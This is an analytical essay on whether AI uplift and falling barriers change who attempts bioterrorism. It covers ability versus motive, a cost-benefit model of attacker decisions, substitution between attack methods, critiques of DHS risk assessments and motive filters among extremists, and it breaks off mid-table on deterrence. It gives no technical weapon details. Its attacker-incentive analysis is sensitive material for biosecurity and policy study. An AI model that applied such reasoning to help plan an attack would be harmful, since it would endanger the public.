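# Do falling barriers to bioterrorism change who attempts it? Judging attackers' incentives and threshold effects in uplift

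## Why easier access might change who attacks

Bioterrorism is the use of disease-causing organisms or biological toxins to kill, sicken or frighten people, by attackers who do not act for a state. Such attacks have been rare. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay that draws on interviews with biosecurity practitioners, Abi Olvera counts one fatal attack since the 1980s. That attack, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people in the United States. Biology has become easier to learn, and AI systems that answer technical questions in plain language may make it easier still. Whether easier access matters depends on why there have been so few attacks.

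The argument for alarm is that mass killing by disease requires both the desire and the ability, and so far few people have had both. People with the ability have spent years in training. They tend to have careers, steady habits and a great deal to lose, and hardly any of them want to kill thousands of strangers. Most people who do want to could never have finished the training. If everyone had the ability, those people could attack, even though nobody's wishes had changed. Even one such person in several million would endanger everyone, because one attacker can start an outbreak of a contagious disease.

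### From Joy to Amodei

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine. He wrote that in the twentieth century nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," and the result would be "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". In an aside, he mentioned Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years: "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Joy had accidents in mind as well as attacks, and he put great weight on self-replication, the capacity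 of an engineered organism or machine to copy itself.

Later writers explicitly separated the wish to attack from the ability to do so. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of advanced AI, credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who wrote about it in 2022 and 2024. In this version, the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one overlap little or not at all, and AI could give the second group the skills of the first.

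Dario Amodei gave the argument its fullest form in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He runs Anthropic, one of the companies whose models are at issue. He quotes Joy at length but leaves out the sentence about knowledge alone. The omission is apt because, by his own account, making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise. He fears a tool that supplies that expertise. Such a tool would "break the correlation between ability and motive" and raise the "disturbed loner" to the level of a trained virologist. He means a negative correlation, and he says only that it "may" exist.

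Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which complicates the claim that skilled people seldom want to attack. Amodei answers with a selection effect. If only skilled people can succeed, successful attackers will be skilled, even if few skilled people want to attack. If skill is no longer needed, he expects less able people with the same wish to come forward, as they already do in school shootings. This answer works for attacks that demand great skill, but much terrorist violence needs only a gun or a vehicle, and difficulty cannot explain why educated people take part in it. The negative correlation between ability and the wish to attack is a reasonable guess about one unusual kind of crime, but little direct evidence supports it.

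### Lack of ability and lack of desire

The rarity of attacks has two competing explanations. The ability explanation is that some people want to carry one out but fail, or never start, because the work is too hard. The desire explanation is that hardly anyone wants to. These explanations lead to different forecasts of what happens once the work becomes easy, and the example of an invented country shows how much the forecasts differ.

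Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 have the skill to carry out an attack. Suppose also that 1,000 adults have a lasting wish to do so under the ability explanation, and 10 under the desire explanation. If wish and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1 under the ability explanation and 0.001 under the desire explanation. The country probably contains no such person in either case, so a history without attacks fits both explanations. If a tool then raises the number of skilled adults to one million, the expected number of people with both becomes 10 under the ability explanation and 0.1 under the desire explanation. Both are hundredfold increases, but only under the ability explanation should the country expect an attacker.

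The result changes if the wish to attack is related to skill. If 1,000 people still have the wish but it is ten times rarer among the skilled, roughly in line with Amodei's guess, the tool multiplies the danger by about a thousand, because the people it newly enables are more likely to want to attack than those who were already able. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti's 2025 report for the research institute GovAI, assumes the opposite, that biologists with laboratory doctorates make attempts at about ten times the rate of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, because biologists are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. With that ratio, the danger in the invented country grows only about elevenfold.

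Righetti's reasoning also suggests the gap may not last. If experts try more often partly because they expect to succeed, other people should also try more often once they expect to succeed. In the scenario with strong AI assistance, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for everyone except the trained biologists.

The desire explanation has one good piece of evidence, though it is weaker than it looks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and more people have advanced training than 25 years ago. Yet the 2001 letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the magazine that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them. But a doctorate is a poor measure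 of ability. Two experts whom Olvera consulted gave estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes, and these ranged from tens of thousands to under a hundred. And if Amodei is right about the correlation, the good conduct of trained biologists doesn't tell us how people without that training would behave.

Olvera's practitioners offer another version of the desire explanation. They hold that some people do want to cause harm, but choose their methods fairly sensibly. An attacker cannot time or aim an epidemic, and a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack serves almost any purpose better. AI also makes several of these alternatives easier. On this view, a general fall in difficulty leads few people to choose biology, and the change to watch for is whether biological weapons become more attractive relative to the alternatives.

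A low number of attempts doesn't show whether few people want to use disease as a weapon or whether the difficulty deters them. Righetti reports the common view that epidemic terrorism is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. Someone who looks into it, judges it hopeless and buys a gun instead leaves the same record as someone who never considered disease. The record is also far too small to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops people, since Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at less than a couple of dozen.

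### What stands in the way

A *barrier to entry* is anything a would-be attacker must overcome before attacking, whether knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, money, time or secrecy. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. The situation without the tool is the *baseline*, and the choice of baseline can change the result. A new model may offer large uplift over an internet search and none over a free model from the year before. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, use "uplift" differently, for the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. Their definition describes the tool, but a very capable tool can still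 give a particular user no uplift in the first sense, if the user could already do the work or cannot act on the advice.

A *novice* is a person without professional laboratory training, though studies set different limits. Righetti's non-experts have at most an undergraduate degree. A *lone actor* is an individual or very small group that no organisation or state directs. Righetti sets the limit at five people, which includes Kaczynski but excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Lone actors need not be novices. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher. The *attempt rate* is the number of people per million per year who make a serious effort at such an attack. Righetti defines serious as at least a month of work within a year, which includes people who give up after six weeks but not those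 who only fantasise.

Of the barriers, knowledge is the one most open to a language model. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, pointed out that a model, unlike a search engine, can combine many sources, pitch the result at a beginner and raise points the user did not know to ask about. Hands-on skill is a mixed case. Some of it consists of small adjustments that experienced people make and seldom write down, and a patient adviser could pass these on. Some of it lives in the hands. Chan and colleagues conclude that lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while expertise and physical execution still constrain them. (How much of the skill resists teaching by text is in dispute, and laboratory trials bear on it.)

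A model can help less with materials, because it can advise a buyer but cannot deliver anything. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also distinguishes the informational stages of an attack from the physical ones, but warns that automated laboratories may turn some physical obstacles into informational ones.

AI could make attackers harder or easier to detect. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that AI offers the adaptability of human guidance together with the security of working alone. An attacker who needs no accomplice doesn't risk being reported by one. But a company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it. Zhang stresses that the company loses this ability once it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a private copy.

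Persistence is easy to overlook because it is a trait of the attacker, not something anyone guards. Amodei includes it in what he calls the best objection to his own argument. The process would take months even with an AI's guidance, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. He thinks this is weak protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists have shown plenty of patience and a rare motive has to appear only once. A model might keep a discouraged beginner going when he would otherwise have stopped, but it helps him more if it shortens the work. In the forecasts Righetti collected, most of the novices' chance of success comes from the few who would persist longest, so a tool that doesn't shorten the task leaves most novices' chances unchanged.

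An attacker has to get past all of these barriers. So if a lack of materials or persistence is what stops people, a model could remove the knowledge barrier entirely and still add almost nobody to the number able to attack.

### More people able, more people trying, more harm

Kempkey and colleagues write the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

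AI could affect each factor separately, by making more people able to succeed, making more people willing to try, or making each successful attack worse. Discussions often blur the difference between ability and willingness. Kempkey and colleagues, for example, list the growing "pool of capable actors" under the attempt rate, although someone who becomes able to attack but doesn't want to adds no attempts. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both attempts and successes, and they state that such judgements cover only the direction of a change, not its size.

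The ability to carry out an attack depends on how hard it really is, but willingness to try depends on how hard it looks. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that if AI assistants "create the perception that performing a laboratory feat is more achievable", more people might try, and one of them might succeed. If people overestimate the tools, attempts can rise while most of them fail. A real fall in difficulty can also go unnoticed for years. The desire to cause harm may change too. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, asks who would want to cause this kind of harm even if all the tools were available, and adds that AI could change the answer by spreading narratives that weaken the norm against biological weapons.

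Research has given these factors unequal attention. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also multiplies attack frequency, chance of success and harm, but for biology it develops only the chance of success and assigns no values to the other two. It therefore gives no figure for attack frequency, which the ability-and-motive claim depends on. Severity is a separate problem, which Sandbrink links mainly to biological design tools. These AI systems learn from biological data and would chiefly extend what sophisticated groups can do. The discussion below covers how many people are able to attack and how many are willing to try.

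The judgement starts with how attackers choose among methods, then turns to how far deterrence and a lack of motive still limit attacks. Past plots, and other harms that became easier or harder to commit, provide a check. The next step is to convert the results of uplift trials into a yearly risk. All of this is needed to judge when a small gain in access causes a large change in risk, and where to set a threshold.

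## Modelling the would-be attacker's choice

An attempt rate is the sum of many individual decisions, so predicting how AI will change it requires some account of how people decide. The usual starting point comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in the essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this account, criminals may want the same things as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts from crime. Becker hoped to do without special theories of the criminal mind, and he meant the same reasoning to cover murder, burglary and tax evasion.

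### The break-even chance of success

In Becker's formula an offender gains an income, which may be partly psychological, and pays a penalty if a court convicts him. He keeps the income either way, so the formula takes it for granted that the crime comes off. That suits a burglary well enough, but most of the doubt about a biological attack concerns whether it would work at all. A version for biological attacks therefore needs a separate chance of success. A person picks the biological method if

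pB − c − qs > U

Here p is the chance of success as he sees it, B is the value he places on success, and c is the effort and time the attempt would take. His chance of being caught is q, and s is the loss he would suffer if caught. U is the value he expects from his best alternative, which might be a shooting, a cyberattack or doing nothing. The units are arbitrary, so doubling B, c, s and U together doesn't change the decision.

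Adding c + qs to both sides and dividing by B gives the break-even chance, the level that p must exceed before the attempt is worthwhile to him:

p* = (U + c + qs) / B

Suppose B = 100, c = 10, qs = 6 and U = 4, so that p* is 0.20. If a tool halves the effort, c falls to 5 and p* to 0.15. Someone who puts his chance of success at 0.17 would now choose to make the attempt. It used to be worth 17 − 16 = 1 to him, less than the 4 he could get elsewhere, and is now worth 17 − 11 = 6. Someone who puts his chance at 0.01 would still not attempt it, because its value to him has only risen from −15 to −10. If the same tool also helps with other kinds of attack and raises U to 12, p* becomes 0.23, and the person at 0.17 keeps to his alternative.

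| Situation | U | c | qs | p* | Person at 0.17 | Person at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.20 | stays out | stays out |
| Tool halves the effort | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.15 | attempts | stays out |
| Tool also improves the alternative | 12 | 5 | 6 | 0.23 | stays out | stays out |

So a biological attack can become much easier without becoming more attractive, because the alternatives may improve by more. Here, their gain of 8 outweighs the attack's saving of 5. The person's perceived chance of success also matters. Even if the work took no effort, p* would be 0.10 with the original U, and someone who put his chances at 0.01 would still not attempt an attack. Only a tool that changed his view of his own chances could change that decision.

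The rule fits both explanations for why attacks are rare. Under the desire explanation, B is small for almost everyone. Someone with B = 15 and the other values unchanged from the start would need a 20/15, or 133 percent, chance of success, so no improvement in his chances could persuade him. Under the ability explanation, a fair number of people have a large B but a tiny p. The rule also fits Amodei's guess about ability and motive. The disturbed loner has little to give up, so his U is low, but his p is close to zero. A trained scientist may have a p of 0.50, but his career raises U, and if U is 60 he needs a p of 0.76 to break even.

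At B = 1,000, the break-even chance of success is only 0.02. Someone with such an extreme B may make an attempt with whatever tools exist, so better tools would mainly affect whether he succeeds.

The rule simplifies the choice in at least two important ways. It treats p and q as separate, but an arrest before the attack also prevents it, so a higher chance of arrest discourages him twice. It also assumes he decides once, when a person would decide again every week and the effort already spent would no longer count. Halfway through the work in the first example, the remaining effort is 5, so he needs a chance of success of only 0.15 to continue, compared with 0.20 to begin. Setbacks make him more likely to quit because they lower p.

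### From one person to a population

When the rule is applied to a population, the number of extra attempts is the number of people whose p lies between the new break-even chance and the old one. Imagine 1,000 people who share the values in the example. If 60 of them put their chances between 0.15 and 0.20 and the rest are near 0.01, halving the effort adds 60 attempts. If all 1,000 are near 0.01, it adds none, even though the work has become easier by the same amount. A tool that then raised everyone from 0.01 to 0.10 would also add none, but another that raised them from 0.10 to 0.16 would add all 1,000. Any claim about a step change in risk therefore depends on whether people cluster near the break-even chance.

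Saving effort draws in people with poorer chances of success. Everyone who was already trying had a chance of success, p, above 0.20, while the newcomers' is between 0.15 and 0.20. Attempts therefore rise by a larger proportion than successes, at least if people judge their chances correctly. A tool that improves the chance of success can raise both attempts and successes.

These distributions seem hard to measure directly because people who want to cause mass harm don't disclose this in surveys. The arithmetic still helps identify which facts would matter. An uplift trial can measure how much a tool improves people's performance, but not how many of them would have been close to trying.

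### Substitution

U, the payoff of the best of the attacker's other methods, deserves as much attention as p. *Substitution* is an attacker's switch from one method to another when their relative costs or chances of success change. Becker's model already included this idea, since a person's offences in it depend partly on the risks and penalties of competing offences, and Becker cites evidence that offenders do switch among them.

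Economists later applied the idea to terrorism. Todd Sandler and Harvey Lapan, in *The Calculus of Dissent* (1988), modelled a terrorist group that chooses where to strike, so that one country's defences can divert an attack to another. Walter Enders and Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), treated a group rather like a household with limited people, money and time. When one kind of attack takes more resources, the group does less of it and more of its close substitutes. Other kinds are complements, which a group uses together, so they tend to rise and fall together. When a method takes fewer resources, the group also has some to spare, which it may use for several kinds of attack. Hijackings and other crimes provide some evidence on whether real attackers behave this way.

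The theory is consistent with the view of Olvera's practitioners that easier biology need not mean more biological attacks. Substitution can also favour biology. If the police get better at stopping shootings, U falls, and biology becomes relatively more attractive without becoming any easier. In the original example, a fall in U from 4 to 0 lowers p* from 0.20 to 0.16, almost as much as halving the effort.

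Substitution changes how much harm each extra biological attempt adds. Someone who gives up a shooting for a biological attack, and correctly puts his chance of success at 0.17, will fail about five times in six. When he fails, fewer people may die than in the shooting he gave up. If he succeeds, the result could be far worse than any shooting. Counting only biological attempts leaves out the shootings that didn't happen, but for contagious disease the harm from the rare success probably outweighs the harm avoided.

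Past success rates are a poor guide to what happens when attackers switch methods. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented record in which attack A succeeded 46 percent of the time and attack B 11 percent. A defender who saw only these totals would protect against A. But elite attackers succeeded in 50 percent of their attempts at A and 91 percent of their few attempts at B, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5 percent at A and 10 percent at B. B is easier for both groups, and looks harder only because mostly ordinary attackers tried it. If the defender makes A harder and everyone moves to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A poor record for biological attacks may likewise reflect how hard they are or who tried them.

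### Do attackers calculate?

Would-be attackers may not be this calculating. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), the political scientist Max Abrahms argued that terrorist groups don't behave as if they were choosing the best means to their political ends. His evidence was that they rarely win their demands by attacking civilians, and that they turn down compromises, change their stated aims, and fight other groups that share those aims. He concluded that people take part in terrorism largely for the bonds they form with fellow members.

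Abrahms's argument is a serious problem for models in which B is a political goal. The decision rule doesn't specify B, so B can include comradeship, revenge or fame. But if B can be anything, the rule can explain any attack after the fact without predicting any. The rule is useful only if people with given motives try more often when the effort falls or their perceived chances rise. If Abrahms is right about motives, they should also affect the choice of method. Months of solitary laboratory work offer little companionship, though a group might value a shared secret project.

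Violence can also be expressive, meaning that the attacker values the act itself, whatever it achieves. The rule can allow for this with an extra term e, the value of trying, which he receives even if he fails:

p* = (U + c + qs − e) / B

With the original values and e = 12, the break-even chance falls from 0.20 to 0.08. With e above 20, he will try however poor his odds, so uplift would affect how many such people succeed but not whether they try.

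The rule also covers people who misjudge their odds, since p is only what the person believes. Someone who believes his chance of success is 0.25 when it is really 0.01 goes ahead and almost certainly fails. People who overestimate their chances will be overrepresented among those who make attempts, because an exaggerated p can lead a person to decide to make an attempt.

Accurate advice, whether from a person or an AI, could reduce the number of attempted attacks and still make a successful one more likely. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. If he can learn nothing more, he tries B. If he can find out beforehand whether each plan would work, he gives up when neither would, which happens 28 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.4). Brown and Cox conclude that better information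 for attackers may reduce threats, and they call this the case with the lowest risk. On their numbers, only the risk of an attempt falls. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent, because he no longer wastes his one attempt on a plan that would fail.

Defenders of the rule can concede most of these points. Becker said that his approach did not assume "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation", and it needs only some people to respond somewhat to difficulty or risk. If nine in ten would-be attackers ignored difficulty completely, halving the effort in the population above would still add about 6 attempts, instead of 60. The studies of seven felonies that Becker cites found that offences fell when conviction became more likely or punishment harsher, and that the likelihood of conviction usually had the stronger effect. In his model, that pattern means offenders like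 risk, and an attacker who likes risk would accept a chance somewhat below p*. But this evidence concerns crimes such as burglary and car theft, and it applies only loosely to people who want to kill thousands.

Fixation on a single method would undermine the rule more than poor arithmetic would. Some people may be drawn to disease as such, and making a gun attack relatively easier will not change their choice, so a rising U offers no protection against them. If most would-be biological attackers are like this, the argument that AI also improves the alternatives is much less reassuring.

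### Fixed probabilities and intelligent adversaries

An analyst can model attackers' decisions, as the rule does, or ask experts how likely each decision is. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked experts when it ranked 28 biological agents by risk in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. Analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step from the decision to attack through to the consequences. Experts gave every branch a probability, including those where terrorists make a choice, much as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the likelihood of that scenario, and multiplying that likelihood by the expected harm gave its risk.

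At the Department of Homeland Security's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the department's assessment of biological threats. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its 2008 report, the committee objected that the assessment treated deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on what an attack would achieve. A terrorist who sees that one target is well defended may pick another, whereas strengthening a city's buildings doesn't change where an earthquake strikes.

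Parnell, who chaired the committee, and four of its other members illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using the department's method would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of target and to the use of aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example proves less than they suggest, because any one plot among thousands has a low probability in advance, and the combined risk of all the plots can still be large. The more serious fault is that the experts' probabilities stay fixed when circumstances change. If a new tool halves the effort an attack takes, the experts have to guess again, and the event tree has no rule for how much to change their estimates.

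The committee proposed three replacements. In each, the analyst specifies what attackers want and can do, and the choice of attack follows from those inputs.

The *bioterrorist decision model* keeps most of the event tree, but at each branch where terrorists choose, it selects the option with the greatest expected damage. American actions and chance events remain uncertain, as they would be for the attacker. To reduce the data it needs, the model drops the stages for how often groups attack and whether they attack more than once. This may be a reasonable simplification for choosing between defences, but it means the model can't show whether AI will produce more attackers. It assumes that an attack happens and works out only what kind, so it has no term for U in the decision rule.

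The *defender-attacker-defender model* has three stages. The government chooses a set of defences d that attackers can see. The attacker then chooses the attack a that does the most damage, and the government responds with whatever mitigation m its earlier choices allow. The best defence is the one that solves

min over d, max over a, min over m: damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)

The National Academies describe this as a very conservative model because it protects against the worst possible attack. If attackers want something other than the greatest damage, the defender does better than the model predicts, so the result is an upper limit on harm rather than a forecast. In an appendix, they call the approach prescriptive, meaning that it is intended to recommend defences rather than describe the world, though they also aim for a realistic picture of attackers' decisions.

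The committee's game-theoretic model represented the attacker's and the defender's choices and added random variation to the expected consequences. It could not choose a whole portfolio of defences, and the committee did not know how long the model would take to run on problems of realistic size.

DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism in its response to a draft of the report. It said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they supplied their probabilities, and that one committee member had defended this possibility at a meeting. It also argued that the proposed replacement, a model in which attackers maximise damage, turns into worst-case planning because it assumes that attackers know which early choices will lead to the most harm. The government itself could not always predict this after a decade of work on the problem. Such a model needs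 data on the "perceived consequences" of each option, which nobody had.

The department was right about perception, which is why p in the decision rule is a belief. A model that gives a beginner perfect foresight will misjudge what he does. But the same gap in the data weakens the department's own method, since an expert who estimates the probability of a choice must also guess what the attacker believes. Intelligence can inform that guess for known organisations, but there may be none on a lone actor who has spoken only to a chatbot, and the argument about AI is mostly about such people. Models that assume attackers maximise damage also suit lone actors badly. The committee supported that assumption with a captured al-Qaeda training manual, which is weaker evidence about lone actors than about al-Qaeda.

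Another difficulty is that DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, so that all the risks summed to 1 or 100. DHS defended this by saying that senior officials wanted relative priorities, and it reported that a simpler analysis had reproduced 75 to 80 percent of its rankings. Relative figures may be enough for dividing a fixed budget among threats, but they would not change if every kind of biological attack became ten times as likely. After the report came out, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

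Published estimates can also affect the behaviour they describe. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who avoids the options the government ranks as most likely, because he expects defences there, and those it ranks as least likely, because he expects to fail. He chooses something in the middle, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, who has no idea what would work, tries whatever the government's analysis identifies as most likely to succeed, so the analysis becomes self-fulfilling. An announcement that an AI model gives novices substantial help could also be self-fulfilling, by raising p among people who would never have tested the model themselves.

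Later work tries to combine the two approaches. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that drops the assumption of common knowledge, which is that each side knows the other's situation and knows that the other knows its own. The analyst models the attacker's decision but treats his beliefs and values as uncertain. For the person at 0.17, an analyst might think a new tool equally likely to leave his U at 4 or raise it to 12. Without the tool he stays out. With it he attempts the attack if U is 4 and stays out if U is 12, so the analyst puts the probability of an attempt at one half. Unlike the probabilities DHS collected from experts, this one is derived from an explicit model of his decision, so it changes when his incentives change.

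Current estimates of AI risk mostly return to fixed inputs, such as the doubled attempt rate in Righetti's scenario. Among science and engineering graduates, that rate rises from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year, while the share able to make a virus rises from about 1 percent to about 11 percent. A graduate who knew only these averages might put his own chance of making the virus at 0.01 without the AI tool and 0.11 with it. Under the decision rule, if his break-even chance is 0.20, as in the first example, he makes no attempt in either case. If he values success twice as highly, his break-even chance is 0.10, and he makes an attempt only with the tool. Doubling the attempt rate is a compromise between these outcomes, and how well it works depends on how strongly would-be attackers want to succeed.

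## Judging what motive and deterrence still hold back

If anyone could make a biological weapon, the number of attacks would depend on how many people wanted to and on what else discouraged them. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, compares two imaginary worlds. One has many technologies that could wipe out its population, but its people are almost never violent. The other has only one such technology but a warlike population, and it is more dangerous. Real populations are mixed, though, and a mostly peaceful one can still include a few people who would attack.

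Righetti groups the doubts about motive under three headings, each of which narrows the pool of potential attackers. Most violent people don't want to kill as many people as possible. Many of those who do would not risk harming their own side. And many of the people left would not spend months on something hard that nobody has done before.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 violent extremists, 50 want as many deaths as possible, 10 of those 50 accept indiscriminate harm, and 1 of those 10 is willing to attempt a biological attack despite the difficulty. If a tool made the work easy without changing what anyone wants, at most 10 people would try instead of 1. If 5 of the 10 had been willing to try anyway, the number could at most double. Easier access can therefore add only as many attempts as there are people held back by difficulty alone.

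The filters are also correlated. Someone who wants a huge death toll is more likely than other extremists to accept indiscriminate harm. In a group of 1,000 extremists, 50 of whom want a huge death toll, 4 percent of the whole group might accept indiscriminate harm, compared with 20 percent of those 50. An analyst who applied the 4 percent rate to the 50 would expect 2 people to meet both conditions instead of 10.

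### Wanting as many deaths as possible

Brian Jenkins founded the terrorism research programme at RAND, an American policy research institute. In 1975 he told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", according to the Los Angeles Times profile *Calmly taking terror's measure* (2008). The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported his view that killing many people with chemical or biological weapons would not serve most groups, because it would not advance a political agenda. He still expected terrorism to become bloodier by the end of the century.

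Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jenkins argued in *The New Age of Terrorism* that terrorists had once held back because of moral scruples and their image of themselves. They also wanted to hold the group together, keep their sympathisers and avoid outrage that would bring a crackdown. Long and brutal conflicts wore these restraints down. Squeamish members left, the news media needed higher death tolls before they paid attention, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political programmes. The worst incidents killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. Jenkins concluded that many terrorists now wanted both a large audience and a large death toll, though some still did less than they could.

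In 2008 Jenkins told a newspaper that terrorists were doing nothing they could not have done 30 years earlier. Truck bombs and suicide missions had been available all along, he said, but terrorists' motivation had changed. If he is right, death tolls rose enormously even though attacks became no easier. For conventional attacks, that supports the view that limited desire held terrorists back, since they left much of their ability to kill unused for decades. It also means that restraint can disappear within a generation, so today's shortage of motive may not last. But the death toll of a decade's worst incident is a poor measure of what terrorists in general want, and Jenkins notes that the yearly number of international incidents stayed in the hundreds.

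Torres asks who would choose to kill everyone if each person on Earth had a "doomsday button". Anyone who pressed it would have to want their own death as well as everyone else's, which rules out most states and political terrorists. Al-Qaeda, for example, wants to change humanity, and a suicide bomber dies for a group that he hopes will survive. That leaves Torres mainly with apocalyptic believers, extremists who blame humanity for destroying nature, and individuals with private grudges, who may be the most numerous. Torres suggests that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed the button.

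The button test misses someone who wants a million deaths but hopes to survive, and who might still release a disease. It also counts people who would press a button but might not do the work an attack requires. The claim about Columbine is a guess about two people who never faced the choice.

Some attackers do seem to have wanted mass death. Righetti's interviewees named Aum Shinrikyo and Kaczynski as people who might have turned to viruses if modern biology had been within their reach. NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, cited a University of Maryland database of more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reported that many of these were probably attempts at mass destruction, but a failed plot is weak evidence of how many people the plotter hoped to kill.

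### Accepting harm to one's own side

An attacker who starts an epidemic cannot choose who dies in it. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. According to Jenkins, even jihadists who believed that God required them to kill unbelievers argued about how many Muslim deaths were acceptable. States have a similar problem. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) judged large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A tool that only makes a contagious weapon easier to build does not make it easier to control, so this reason not to use one remains.

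Lone actors may care less because, as Righetti points out, they have fewer allies. He also cites later work by Torres on online communities that discuss using pathogens and accept the collateral damage. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) used two databases to compare lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations that had pursued unconventional weapons. The lone actors and cells cared less about collective religious or ethnic causes and more about narrow or purely personal ones.

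Someone with no cause has no supporters to protect, but a personal grievance is usually against a particular employer, school or official, and revenge on them doesn't require thousands of deaths. Still, *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a summary of the Maryland databases, reports that many criminals who used such materials attacked the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, and that some caused large numbers of casualties through ignorance or indifference. Most of these crimes involved chemicals, so they show a disregard for bystanders but not a willingness to start an epidemic.

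### Trying something hard and new

According to Righetti, no terrorist has yet succeeded with an infectious pathogen. Terrorists can be wary of ambitious plans, and even al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity.

Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors' plots with unconventional weapons had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organisations. Pinson said at a research event that lone actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", according to *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* from START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research consortium. Lone actors and cells accounted for 14 percent of 458 recorded events between 1990 and 2011. Of their events, 51 percent ended in an attack, compared with 42 percent for organisations. They may have chosen easier plots, or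 the databases may miss more of the plots they abandoned, because a person who works alone and stops leaves little trace.

Ackerman and Pinson also found that lone actors largely fit their ambitions to their capabilities. Lone actors who seem uninterested in biology may therefore just be realistic about their skills. This is a reason to worry about AI, because some of them will plan more ambitious attacks if AI lets them do more.

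Binder's figures suggest the same. Among 593 events from 1990 to 2024, he counts 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a later plot with conventional weapons. In those cases, the plotters still wanted to attack but changed their method. If they gave up the first plot because it was too difficult, an easier method might have kept them going. Binder calls for research into why people give up, because the databases don't establish the reasons.

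Lack of precedent is a separate obstacle from difficulty, and AI does not remove it directly. Righetti says novelty may even attract some people, because a new kind of attack would shock the public and draw attention. He also suggests that heavy news coverage of a dangerous virus might prompt several attempts at once. COVID-19 was a fair test of this idea for established groups, and it does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. A successful attack would be a stronger prompt than a natural outbreak, because it would show imitators that such an attack is possible. By making a first success more likely, AI could indirectly weaken the restraint that comes from lack of precedent.

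### Punishment, denial and lost sympathy

Someone who passes all three filters may still be deterred. *Deterrence by punishment* discourages an attack through the prospect of capture and a penalty, while *deterrence by denial* does so by making failure likely. An attacker may also fear losing the sympathy of supporters, who could stop sending money and recruits after an atrocity. In the decision rule, punishment raises the expected penalty, denial lowers the chance of success or adds to the effort, and lost sympathy reduces the value of success. How well each works depends on the attacker.

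| Attacker | Punishment | Denial | Lost sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Strong, if others can trace the attack | Weak | Moderate |
| Organised group | Moderate | Moderate | Strong, if it depends on outside supporters |
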